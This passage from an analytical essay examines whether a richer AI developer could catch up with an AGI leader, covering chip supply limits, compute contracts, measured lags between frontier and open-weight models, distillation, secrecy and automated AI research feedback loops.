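If a follower wants more chips than existing factories can make, it also has to wait for factories to be upgraded or built. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade takes two years and a new plant takes four to five. As a rough rule, each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the wait.

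The table shows the results of the catch-up formula for these delays. As before, the leader starts six months ahead and works in real time, and the follower works ten times as fast once it has its hardware.

| Source of compute | Delay (d) | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| The follower's own customers | about 0 | 20 days |
| Renting a running data center | 1 month | 1.8 months |
| Installing chips it already has | up to 3 months | up to 4 months |
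| Ordering chips and installing them | 7–9 months | 8–11 months |
| Building a gigawatt data center | 12–43 months | 14–48 months |
| Building a chip factory | 4–5 years | 4.5–5.6 years |

The top rows are too optimistic, because a follower can't get enough compute that quickly to work ten times as fast. Suppose it knows the recipe and has as much research compute as the leader, and that returns are as weak as Gan assumes, so four times the compute only doubles the pace. If it takes all its customers' chips and doubles its research compute today, it works 1.4 times as fast and catches up in about 14 and a half months. If it carries on as before for a year and then gets ten times the compute, it catches up in about 15 months. If it does both, it catches up in 12 and a half months.

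A small increase in compute now can be worth as much as a very large one next year. The follower can free up compute quickly by dropping its customers, but the leader can do the same just as quickly.

### The ceiling

For the first few months, a follower can use only chips that already exist, so the world's stock of them limits how far it can scale up.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts different chips in H100-equivalents. It divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures come from specification sheets and leave out memory speed, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may perform quite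 differently.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were still waiting for installation. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running if the average delay was three months, and 12 million if it was six. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of the total. If it had taken every working AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown only

1 / 0.15 ≈ 7 to 1 / 0.10 = 10 times.

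OpenAI's share is also uncertain. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. If the uncertain figures are all off in the same direction, the ceiling could be as low as 5.5 or as high as 13. The September estimates also cover four other developers, so the same calculation works for them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Increase from taking all working chips |
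|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 7–9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 8–10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 10–13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 12–16 times |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 20–26 times |

Together, the five used between 38% and 51% of all working AI compute. If OpenAI had taken all the compute the other four weren't using, it would have had four to seven times as much as it did.

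The ceiling has probably fallen since. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to grow about fourfold during the year and the world's about threefold. That would give OpenAI a share of 13% to 20% at the end of 2026, and a ceiling of 5- to 7.5-fold growth. Epoch AI also calculated that if OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power kept growing a third faster than the world's, the two companies would together use about 80% of all AI compute within five years. If they split that equally, neither could grow more than 2.5-fold, even by taking all the AI compute it didn't already have.

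This is a serious problem for the old argument. With Gan's returns, working ten times as fast takes a hundred times the compute, and that much isn't available to any of these five.

### Shortages and long contracts

In practice, a buyer in late 2026 could get only a small part of this compute. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them was growing three- to fourfold. The hourly price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% that year.

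Parts are also scarce. Patel says that makers of memory and of substrates, the bases manufacturers attach chips to during packaging, are raising their prices very quickly. More money won't fix this soon. Chip factories, for example, need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs mirrors from Carl Zeiss, and each supplier expands only once it believes that the demand will last. Local opposition adds to the delays. By August 2026, according to Fortune, 18 American states had restricted data centers or were considering significant restrictions.

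Customers have also reserved much of the capacity still being built. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to its October securities filing. About $417 billion of this was for capacity that starts in 2026 or 2027, under contracts lasting one to 20 years.

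Similarly, CoreWeave's customers had ordered nearly $100 billion of computing that it had yet to provide, according to its *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) in May. By November the figure was $132.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave expected about $13 billion of revenue in 2026, so the orders outstanding in November were worth about ten years of revenue at that rate.

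Leading developers can borrow easily, but the companies that build for them may not be able to. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reported that the company would not take on new unsecured debt for now. A follower that relies on a cloud company to build for it could be delayed if that company has trouble borrowing.

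### Whether an AGI would outbid everyone else

Someone who believes the old argument could reply that these prices and contracts reflect what AI is worth today. A working AGI would be worth far more, so its developer could outbid every other user.

There are good reasons to believe this. Patel points out that almost anyone can rent chips at the usual price, run a free Chinese model on them and make a profit. The leading developers already earn two to four times that price, which is how Anthropic could afford to pay SpaceX so much. In the same interview, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposed that a gigawatt could run about a million AI workers. If each did work worth $100,000 a year, the gigawatt would bring in $100 billion a year, or $100 million per megawatt. Few companies that use chips to recommend videos or generate images could turn down an offer anywhere near that. Many customers with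 long contracts would probably give up their capacity too, if paid enough.

But only the leader has an AGI and can make this offer. A follower has to persuade lenders to finance chips at AGI prices before it has an AGI to sell. In an open auction, chips would therefore tend to go to the leader. Similarly, in the Colossus 1 deal, SpaceXAI rented its chips to Anthropic after falling behind it.

A rival would have a better chance of catching up if the leader couldn't earn money from its AGI. Patel notes that when developers hold back their best models for safety reasons, they earn less per megawatt and can't bid as much for compute. A regulator that stopped the leader from selling its AGI, but let a rival buy chips, would help the rival a great deal.

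Buying everything would also be expensive. Renting 16 million H100-equivalents for a year at $2 an hour would cost about $280 billion. The owners would raise their prices as soon as they saw what the buyer was doing, and at $6 an hour the total would be about $840 billion. That is more than the $770 billion Epoch AI projected in June for the combined capital spending of all the hyperscalers in 2026.

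### Buyers that don't need an auction

Cloud companies already have the chips. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A cloud company that wanted to catch up with a leader renting its chips could stop offering new contracts and keep the chips for itself. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its suppliers are also its competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs."

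Existing contracts would slow this down, and Anthropic is trying to depend less on these companies. It has signed five-year leases worth $125.2 billion with partners who will run data centers for it. According to Patel, Meta and SpaceX build data centers without waiting for a customer, then decide whether to use the chips or rent them out. This gives them more freedom than most owners and makes them better placed to catch up than a follower that has only money.

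A government could take chips by law instead of buying them. The five largest owners are all American, so the United States government could in principle seize most of the world's AI compute with a few orders. It has never tried this, and the companies would fight it in court. If the leader were American, the government would also have little reason to build a rival, because it could give the chips to the leader instead.

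China has a stronger reason to pool its chips, but it has fewer of them. Patel estimates that the world will add about 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, less than a tenth of it in China. Apart from ByteDance, the leading Chinese developers have 100 to 200 megawatts each. If the government gave one of them all of China's new capacity for the year, up to 3 gigawatts, that developer could have 15 or more times as much compute as before. This supports AI Futures Project's point about pooling. But the developer would still have less than the 5 gigawatts Patel expects Anthropic to have by the end of the year, and many of its chips would be worse.

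### Whether scattered chips can serve one system

Chips that a follower collects from many owners will be spread across many sites. This hardly matters for running copies of a finished AGI, because each site can run its own copies. Erdil's formula implies that one copy of Llama 3 70B runs fastest on 26 chips, and even a much larger model would fit easily inside one data center.

Different types of chip are more of a problem. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and its filing describes years of significant investment in software that divides work among them. A follower that suddenly acquired a similar mixture would need such software before it could use all the chips well.

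Training a model across several sites is possible but difficult, because the chips have to keep exchanging results. Patel says the main stage of Claude Mythos's training took about two months and used less than 200 megawatts at one site, although Anthropic had far more capacity elsewhere. Later stages, in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results, are easier to divide because separate sites can run the practice attempts.

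A follower that knows the recipe could therefore match a run of that size with one rental like Colossus 1. Getting the site would take about a month, and training the model would take less than two. A run ten times as large would need up to 2 gigawatts for two months, and very few sites are that big. On 340 megawatts, the larger run would take about a year, which is as long as the fastest builders take to build a gigawatt data center.

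## How quickly others have caught up, and by what means

The catch-up times in the last section assume the argument's third premise, that the follower already knows how to build the leader's system. AI companies have been matching each other's models long enough to provide a test of it.

### How to measure a lag

To measure a lag, researchers need to score different models on one scale. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026.

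Most researchers then start with the follower's model and look back to when the leader reached the same level. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. For each model, he counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, matching Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because Moonshot had released nothing better in the meantime.

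Another way to measure the gap is to pick one of the leader's models and see how long others take to match it. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as the open-weight model that caught up with it, about 14 months later. The old argument is about this kind of delay, but nobody can yet measure it for the newest model. On the index Raschka used, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 in early December and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. An open-weight model might reach 368 in two months or in a year.

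Even two retrospective measures of the same lag can give different results. Suppose the leader releases a model in January and a better one in July, and a follower matches the January model in September. By Raschka's rule, which counts from the January release, the follower is eight months behind. In a May 2026 study, Epoch AI counted from the last day on which the leader's best model was no better than the follower's. Here that day falls just before the July release, so the lag would be about two months.

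A follower can also stay a short time behind without catching up. AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

### What distorts the measurements

Developers delay the release of some models and never release others. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. Measured from that date, DeepSeek-V2's lag is 21 months instead of 14. Followers hold models back too, but a leader that is far ahead has less reason to hurry.

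The choice of benchmarks matters even more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, shows how much:

- *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. There, DeepSeek-V3 was about level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind.
- SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks and found it nearly level with GPT-4o, which was seven months old.
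- On the version of the ECI that Epoch AI published in October 2025, it scored higher than any proprietary model released before September 2024, which makes the lag about three and a half months.

Public benchmarks probably understate how far behind followers are. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Lags are also longer on unusual skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test that involves reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

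### The record since GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind matched it seven months later, when it finished training a larger model, Gopher, but didn't announce Gopher for another year. Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after GPT-3 came out. DeepMind and Meta both had far more money behind them than OpenAI did.

The table gives some later matches. The times run from the leader's release to the follower's.

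| Leader's model | Model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, used in ChatGPT (November 2022) | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 20 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 12 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 | 14 months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 months |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |

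The times seem to get shorter, but different groups measured them on different benchmarks, and hand-picked cases of this kind favor famous successes.

 Averages over many models are better evidence.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the best models by an average of about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or six if catching up required a strictly higher score, with no allowance for statistical error. After the release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimated that the gap had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. In December, Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

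Lags in cybersecurity are longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. That placed it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the leading models had reached 171. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, found GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

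These results fit the low end of Amodei's estimate. He said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

### Catching up with less compute

The followers with the shortest lags mostly had much less compute than the leaders, which suggests that money was not what closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and offers a speculative guess that o1 took ten times that. China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, and the United States 72%, according to Epoch AI.

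In an even more extreme case, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on the ECI with about 1/86 of the compute.

So the record supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that a rich follower can take the lead just by spending more. The followers in these cases had to get more out of each chip than the leader did, and a rough calculation shows how much more. The compute used in the largest training runs grew a little over fourfold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4. If better methods also made each operation three times as effective every year, the leader's effective compute grew about 12-fold a year, and a follower with a tenth of the compute and the same methods would be about 11 months behind.

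A follower four months behind the leader must be getting about four times as much out of each computing operation. If the lag is really six months, the follower is getting about three times as much. If it is eight to ten months, as measured on the private benchmarks, the follower is getting less than twice as much, and its shortcuts matter much less.

Epoch AI considers three possible shortcuts for followers: inventing better methods than the leader's, copying the leader's methods, or training on the output of the leader's models. It doubts that companies with less compute invent new methods faster, because testing them takes a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer. But a shortage of chips gives developers a reason to look for more efficient methods, and Moonshot credits Kimi K3's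 improvement mainly to its own changes to the model's architecture.

### Published and copied ideas

A follower can learn a lot without a full description of the leader's method. In late 2020, DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but at first described only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored 80.3% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%.

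Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, spread in a similar way. OpenAI announced o1 without explaining in detail how it trained the model, and several companies had their own versions within months. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. Knowing that something is possible helps by itself, because a company can assign people to it without worrying that the idea is a dead end.

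How much compute this saves is hard to estimate. By one economic estimate of similar spillovers between companies, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology do 10% more research. Epoch AI points out that this is far from enough to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. A follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would still need about three months to train its own. The leader can also copy the follower's published ideas. Z.ai and MiniMax still spend most of their research compute on experiments, which they wouldn't need to run if they could simply copy.

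### Hired staff

Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Nobody seems to have measured how many months of work this saves.

A rich follower has an advantage in hiring. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, American pay is about twice as high. So most of the Chinese companies in the record above could not outbid the leaders for staff while they were catching up. But the leader can also use high salaries to keep its own staff or recruit a follower's best people.

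### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Epoch AI considers distillation the most promising way for a poorer company to keep up, and guesses that it can make compute several times as effective. This is close to the factor of three or four in the calculation above.

The evidence comes from several small cases. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME mathematics competition problems, compared with R1's 79.8%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so a model can be too small to learn most of what a larger model can do. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several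 times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

A follower can collect enough of a leading model's outputs to train on through an ordinary customer account. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek's examples from R1 came to about 4 billion tokens.

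In 2026 American developers tightened their defenses against distillation, and Chinese companies then released few notable models for about two months. Some people took this as proof that the Chinese companies depended on distillation. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves this, because Moonshot improved its model with the defenses in place.

Kimi K3.1 Pro counts against the claim that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation, but it isn't a clean test. It is Kimi K3 with further training, and Moonshot released K3 in July (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Moonshot could also have used data it had collected earlier.

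Distillation can bring a follower's model close to the leader's but not past it, and it works only while the leader lets outsiders use its model.

### Followers with plenty of money

Google, xAI and Meta are closer to the follower in the old argument, because all three could afford at least as much hardware as the leaders. The table compares their models with a leading rival's on the ECI. Each score is uncertain by several points, so small differences mean little.

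| Model | Released | Score | Leading rival at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 147.4 | o3, 147.3 | level |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 3.5 ahead |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 155.9 | 0.7 ahead |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 2.6 behind |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 166 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 3 behind |

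Google matched GPT-4 nine months after its release by announcing Gemini Ultra, which it had trained with more than twice as much compute. Catching up with OpenAI's newest model took much longer, because OpenAI kept improving its models. Google did so with Gemini 2.5 Pro around June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Gemini 3 Pro moved ahead in November 2025, but 23 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which was slightly better.

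Google caught up without using vastly more compute, since its AI lab still had slightly less than OpenAI at the end of 2025. Its position has fluctuated since then. Epoch AI found that Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of the leaders in October 2026, Google's closest approach since February. Within a month, Claude Fable 5.2 had widened the gap to eight points.

xAI is the best evidence of how much money can help a company catch up. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4. It hired researchers from established labs, built Colossus 1 very quickly and trained Grok 4 with more compute than anyone was known to have used before. Two years after the company's launch, Grok 4 was level with the best models in the world, which a company with ordinary funding could not have achieved.

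OpenAI's GPT-5 came out four weeks after Grok 4 and scored 2.6 points higher, with roughly an eighth of the training compute. The compute estimates for both models are speculative, but the difference is large. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

Meta has been both close to the frontier and well behind it. It trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time. Epoch AI rated the two as level, so for a few weeks open-weight models had no lag. Meta caught up when it had used more compute than the leader, as one would expect from the old argument.

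Then OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and Meta was slow to respond. In April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored lower on the ECI than the March version of DeepSeek-V3, although Meta was far richer than DeepSeek. That summer, Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and offered very high pay to researchers from its rivals. By the end of the year, the lab had a little over half as much compute as OpenAI. In April 2026, about nine months after it began, the lab released Muse Spark, which reached a score that Anthropic and OpenAI had passed two months earlier.

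Meta's next large model, Muse Wonder, introduced in October 2026, did worse by comparison. Meta had much more compute than Moonshot, but Franzen reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Muse Wonder on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores of 55 for Kimi and 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis gave the standard version of Muse Wonder 44.

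None of the three companies caught up in weeks. The quickest, Meta's new lab, took nine months to get within two months of the leaders, and it could build on Meta's existing staff and data centers. All three got close to the frontier by spending money, but they gained or lost their places there largely through research.

These cases only partly test the old argument, because none of the three followers had close to a hundred times the leader's compute. The largest advantage was xAI's eightfold one over GPT-5, and that was for a single training run. A follower with a much larger advantage might do better, although it would have trouble finding the chips, as the last section showed.

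### If the leader keeps its recipe secret

Every follower in this record knew that the leader's system existed and roughly what kind of system it was, and most could also use it as customers. The leading AGI project might give its rivals none of this help.

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest case to a system that its developer held back. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organizations, because the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that similarly capable models had arrived. GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks, and anyone could download it. By Barry's scores, it had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview, trailing by five points.

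Restricting access to Mythos therefore didn't keep others from its abilities for long, though Z.ai had other ways to learn. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos and scored only three points lower in cybersecurity. Anthropic had also publicly described what Mythos could do. The two companies reached this level at about the same time, which suggests that neither needed a secret idea. They were scaling up methods that the whole industry already used.

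If the first AGI comes from the same methods, several companies will probably be close behind without having to copy anything. They might need a few months to find the missing details. A follower that has to order and install chips would wait seven to nine months anyway, so it could do much of the search in that time with little added delay.

But Byrnes expects a new kind of algorithm, and nobody has yet had to copy one from a developer that wanted to hide it. Followers couldn't distill the system if the leader let nobody use it, and published papers would be about the wrong methods. Followers would have to hire someone who knew the secret, steal it or discover it themselves. If that took three years, even a follower that worked ten times as fast from then on would need almost three and a half years to catch up with the real-time leader in the worked example.

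## Whether the leader can stay ahead while others scale up

The fifth premise is that the leader doesn't pull further ahead while followers search for the recipe and wait for their chips. Whether this holds depends partly on who gains more as AI gets cheaper for everyone, and partly on how much an AGI can speed up its own developer's research.

### Why the biggest spender stays ahead

Progress in AI helps rich and poor developers at the same time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes this with a simple formula. A system's performance, p, depends on i, the money its developer invests in training compute:

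p = f(i).

The function f combines how much computing a dollar buys with how well the algorithms use it. As both improve, a given level of performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys a better system (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

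An example with invented numbers shows both effects. One developer spends $1 billion on each new system, and another spends $100 million. Spending ten times as much adds 10 points to a system's score. After two years, better chips and algorithms let developers reach the same score for a tenth of the money.

| Year | Score for $1 billion | Score for $100 million | Cost of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
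| 0 | 100 | 90 | $1 billion |
| 2 | 110 | 100 | $100 million |
| 4 | 120 | 110 | $10 million |

The last column shows the access effect, and the two before it show the performance effect. The poorer developer reaches a score of 100 two years after the richer one, which has moved on to 110 by then. The gap never closes, because the same progress helps both. In this example, the lag in years is

2 × log<sub>10</sub>(larger budget / smaller budget).

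A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is two years behind, and one with half of it is about seven months behind. The gap grows if the leader also raises its budget every year, as the leading AI companies have done.

The formula favors the developer that spends the most, which may not be the one that builds AGI first. If the $100 million developer finds a method that makes its money go 30 times as far, its score rises from 90 to about 105, above the richer developer's 100. But once the richer developer learns the method, it scores about 115 without spending any more. The old argument therefore holds in this case, because the first developer stays ahead only as long as it can keep its method secret.

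A ceiling on performance would help the poorer developer catch up. If no system could score above 115, the richer developer would reach the ceiling in year 3 and the poorer one in year 5. Programs that read handwritten digits reached such a ceiling in the early 2000s, when they passed 99% accuracy. But Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even then, the richer developer can still run more copies or faster ones. In direct competition, such as financial trading, even a tiny advantage can be worth a lot.

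Unequal access to ideas can help either side. The formula assumes that everyone has the same f, but leading developers now publish very little. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of these details about GPT-4 in 2023. Some companies also design their own chips, and they probably get them earlier and more cheaply than their customers do.

Secret methods can offset a rival's much larger budget. If better methods make each operation three times as effective every year, a leader with 15 months of unpublished progress gets about four times as much out of each chip as its rivals do. That would cancel out the roughly fourfold advantage in compute that a hyperscaler might have over a leading developer.

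### An AGI that does AI research

The leader could also use its AGI to find better methods. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organization Forethought, examines what happens if AI can do all the work of AI research. The AI finds better software, which lets the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, and those researchers find further improvements. This software feedback loop needs no new chips, so the leader could start it while its followers were still waiting for their chips.

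But research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Eth and Davidson illustrate the two forces with a single AGI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AGIs. The pace of progress after that depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

| Doubling of efficiency | AGIs at work | Papers needed, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers needed, if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
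|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

In the first case, progress slows, although the number of AGIs keeps doubling. In the second, progress speeds up, and in theory there would be infinitely many doublings within eight months, but physical limits would eventually stop it. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to be just above human level, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible.

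The general condition uses a number called r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Each doubling takes

2<sup>(1/r − 1)</sup>

times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7 each takes 35% longer, and with r = 3 each takes 37% less time.

Suppose a follower orders chips on the day the leader automates its research, and has them running eight months later. For illustration, Eth and Davidson assume that the leader's first doubling takes a month. If r = 0.7, the leader's software is more than 16 times as good as at the start when the follower's chips begin running. If r = 1, it is 256 times as good, and if r = 3, the leader will have hit some limit within three months.

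So the leader could extend its lead even if progress slowed. In the worked example, a follower with a lot of new hardware worked at ten times real time. If research speed rose in line with software, a leader that started at real time would pass the follower's speed after about five months, even with r = 0.7. The follower would then never catch up unless it also got the new software. This calculation overstates the leader's gain, because some of the improvement would go into running more copies, and ten researchers don't finish a project in a tenth of the time.

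### How large r is

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the doubling time of research effort by the doubling time of software efficiency. Epoch AI's median estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as new abilities and improvements developers add after the main stage of training. With those included, Eth and Davidson guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. But all of the estimates come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, while the feedback loop is supposed to work with the chips the leader already has.

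The main objection to the feedback loop is that AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so a million AGIs with a fixed number of chips might mostly wait for their turn to run an experiment. Larger computers may also have made some past discoveries easy, because each increase in scale let researchers try methods that nobody could test before.

Eth and Davidson give several replies. More efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones: OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AGIs could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. They could work on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools.

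These replies are reasonable, but they don't fully answer the objection. If the best system is very large, experiments on small ones may stop being informative, and useful experiments would then need more computing power as the system grows. The historical evidence doesn't settle the question. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and algorithms have kept improving, which suggests that experiments close to full size aren't essential. But each leading company's own budget was growing too, so it could still run many fairly large experiments.

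Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers' work can replace compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If it can do so easily, a large staff of AGIs could keep progress accelerating on the same chips. Otherwise, the chips would limit how fast progress could go, however many AGIs there were. They fitted two versions of their model and got different results, so the question remains open.

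Training time could also slow the leader, since a new system can take months to train. If the first training run after the automation of research takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But to shorten its runs, the leader has to give up some of the efficiency it could have used to train better systems. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the time from the first fully automated research to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long.

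Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed hardware, and put the chance of accelerating progress in that case at 30% to 60%. In practice, the leader would probably also be adding chips, which makes acceleration more likely.

### What the follower gains from the same AGI

The feedback loop could also help a rich follower. Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, published a post on whether leading developers could build extremely powerful AI without first expanding the world's chip production. In the discussion below it is a rough guess that research output is proportional to

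compute<sup>0.4</sup> × labor<sup>0.6</sup>.

If an AGI makes the leader's researchers ten times as fast, the formula implies that they make progress four times as fast on the same chips. A follower without the AGI would need about 32 times the leader's compute to keep up. No leading developer could get that much, even by taking every AI chip in the world.

A follower that has the same AGI is in a much better position, because its chips can run AI researchers as well as experiments. The same discussion assumes that ten times as many researchers are only about five times as productive, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Under both assumptions, a follower with four times the leader's compute would work about three times as fast, rather than twice as fast as under Gan's assumption. In the worked example, it would close the leader's six-month head start in about three months instead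 of six if it began at once. If it had to wait a year for its hardware, it would need between 20 and 21 months instead of 30.

Automated research therefore makes the third premise even more important. It increases how much a rich follower gains from its money if it knows the recipe, and makes the follower fall behind much faster if it doesn't.

### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

Part of this loop is already running, although people are still in charge of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is speeding up the company's work but can't yet design and develop its own successor without human help.

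*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides an outside measurement by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and conducting about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

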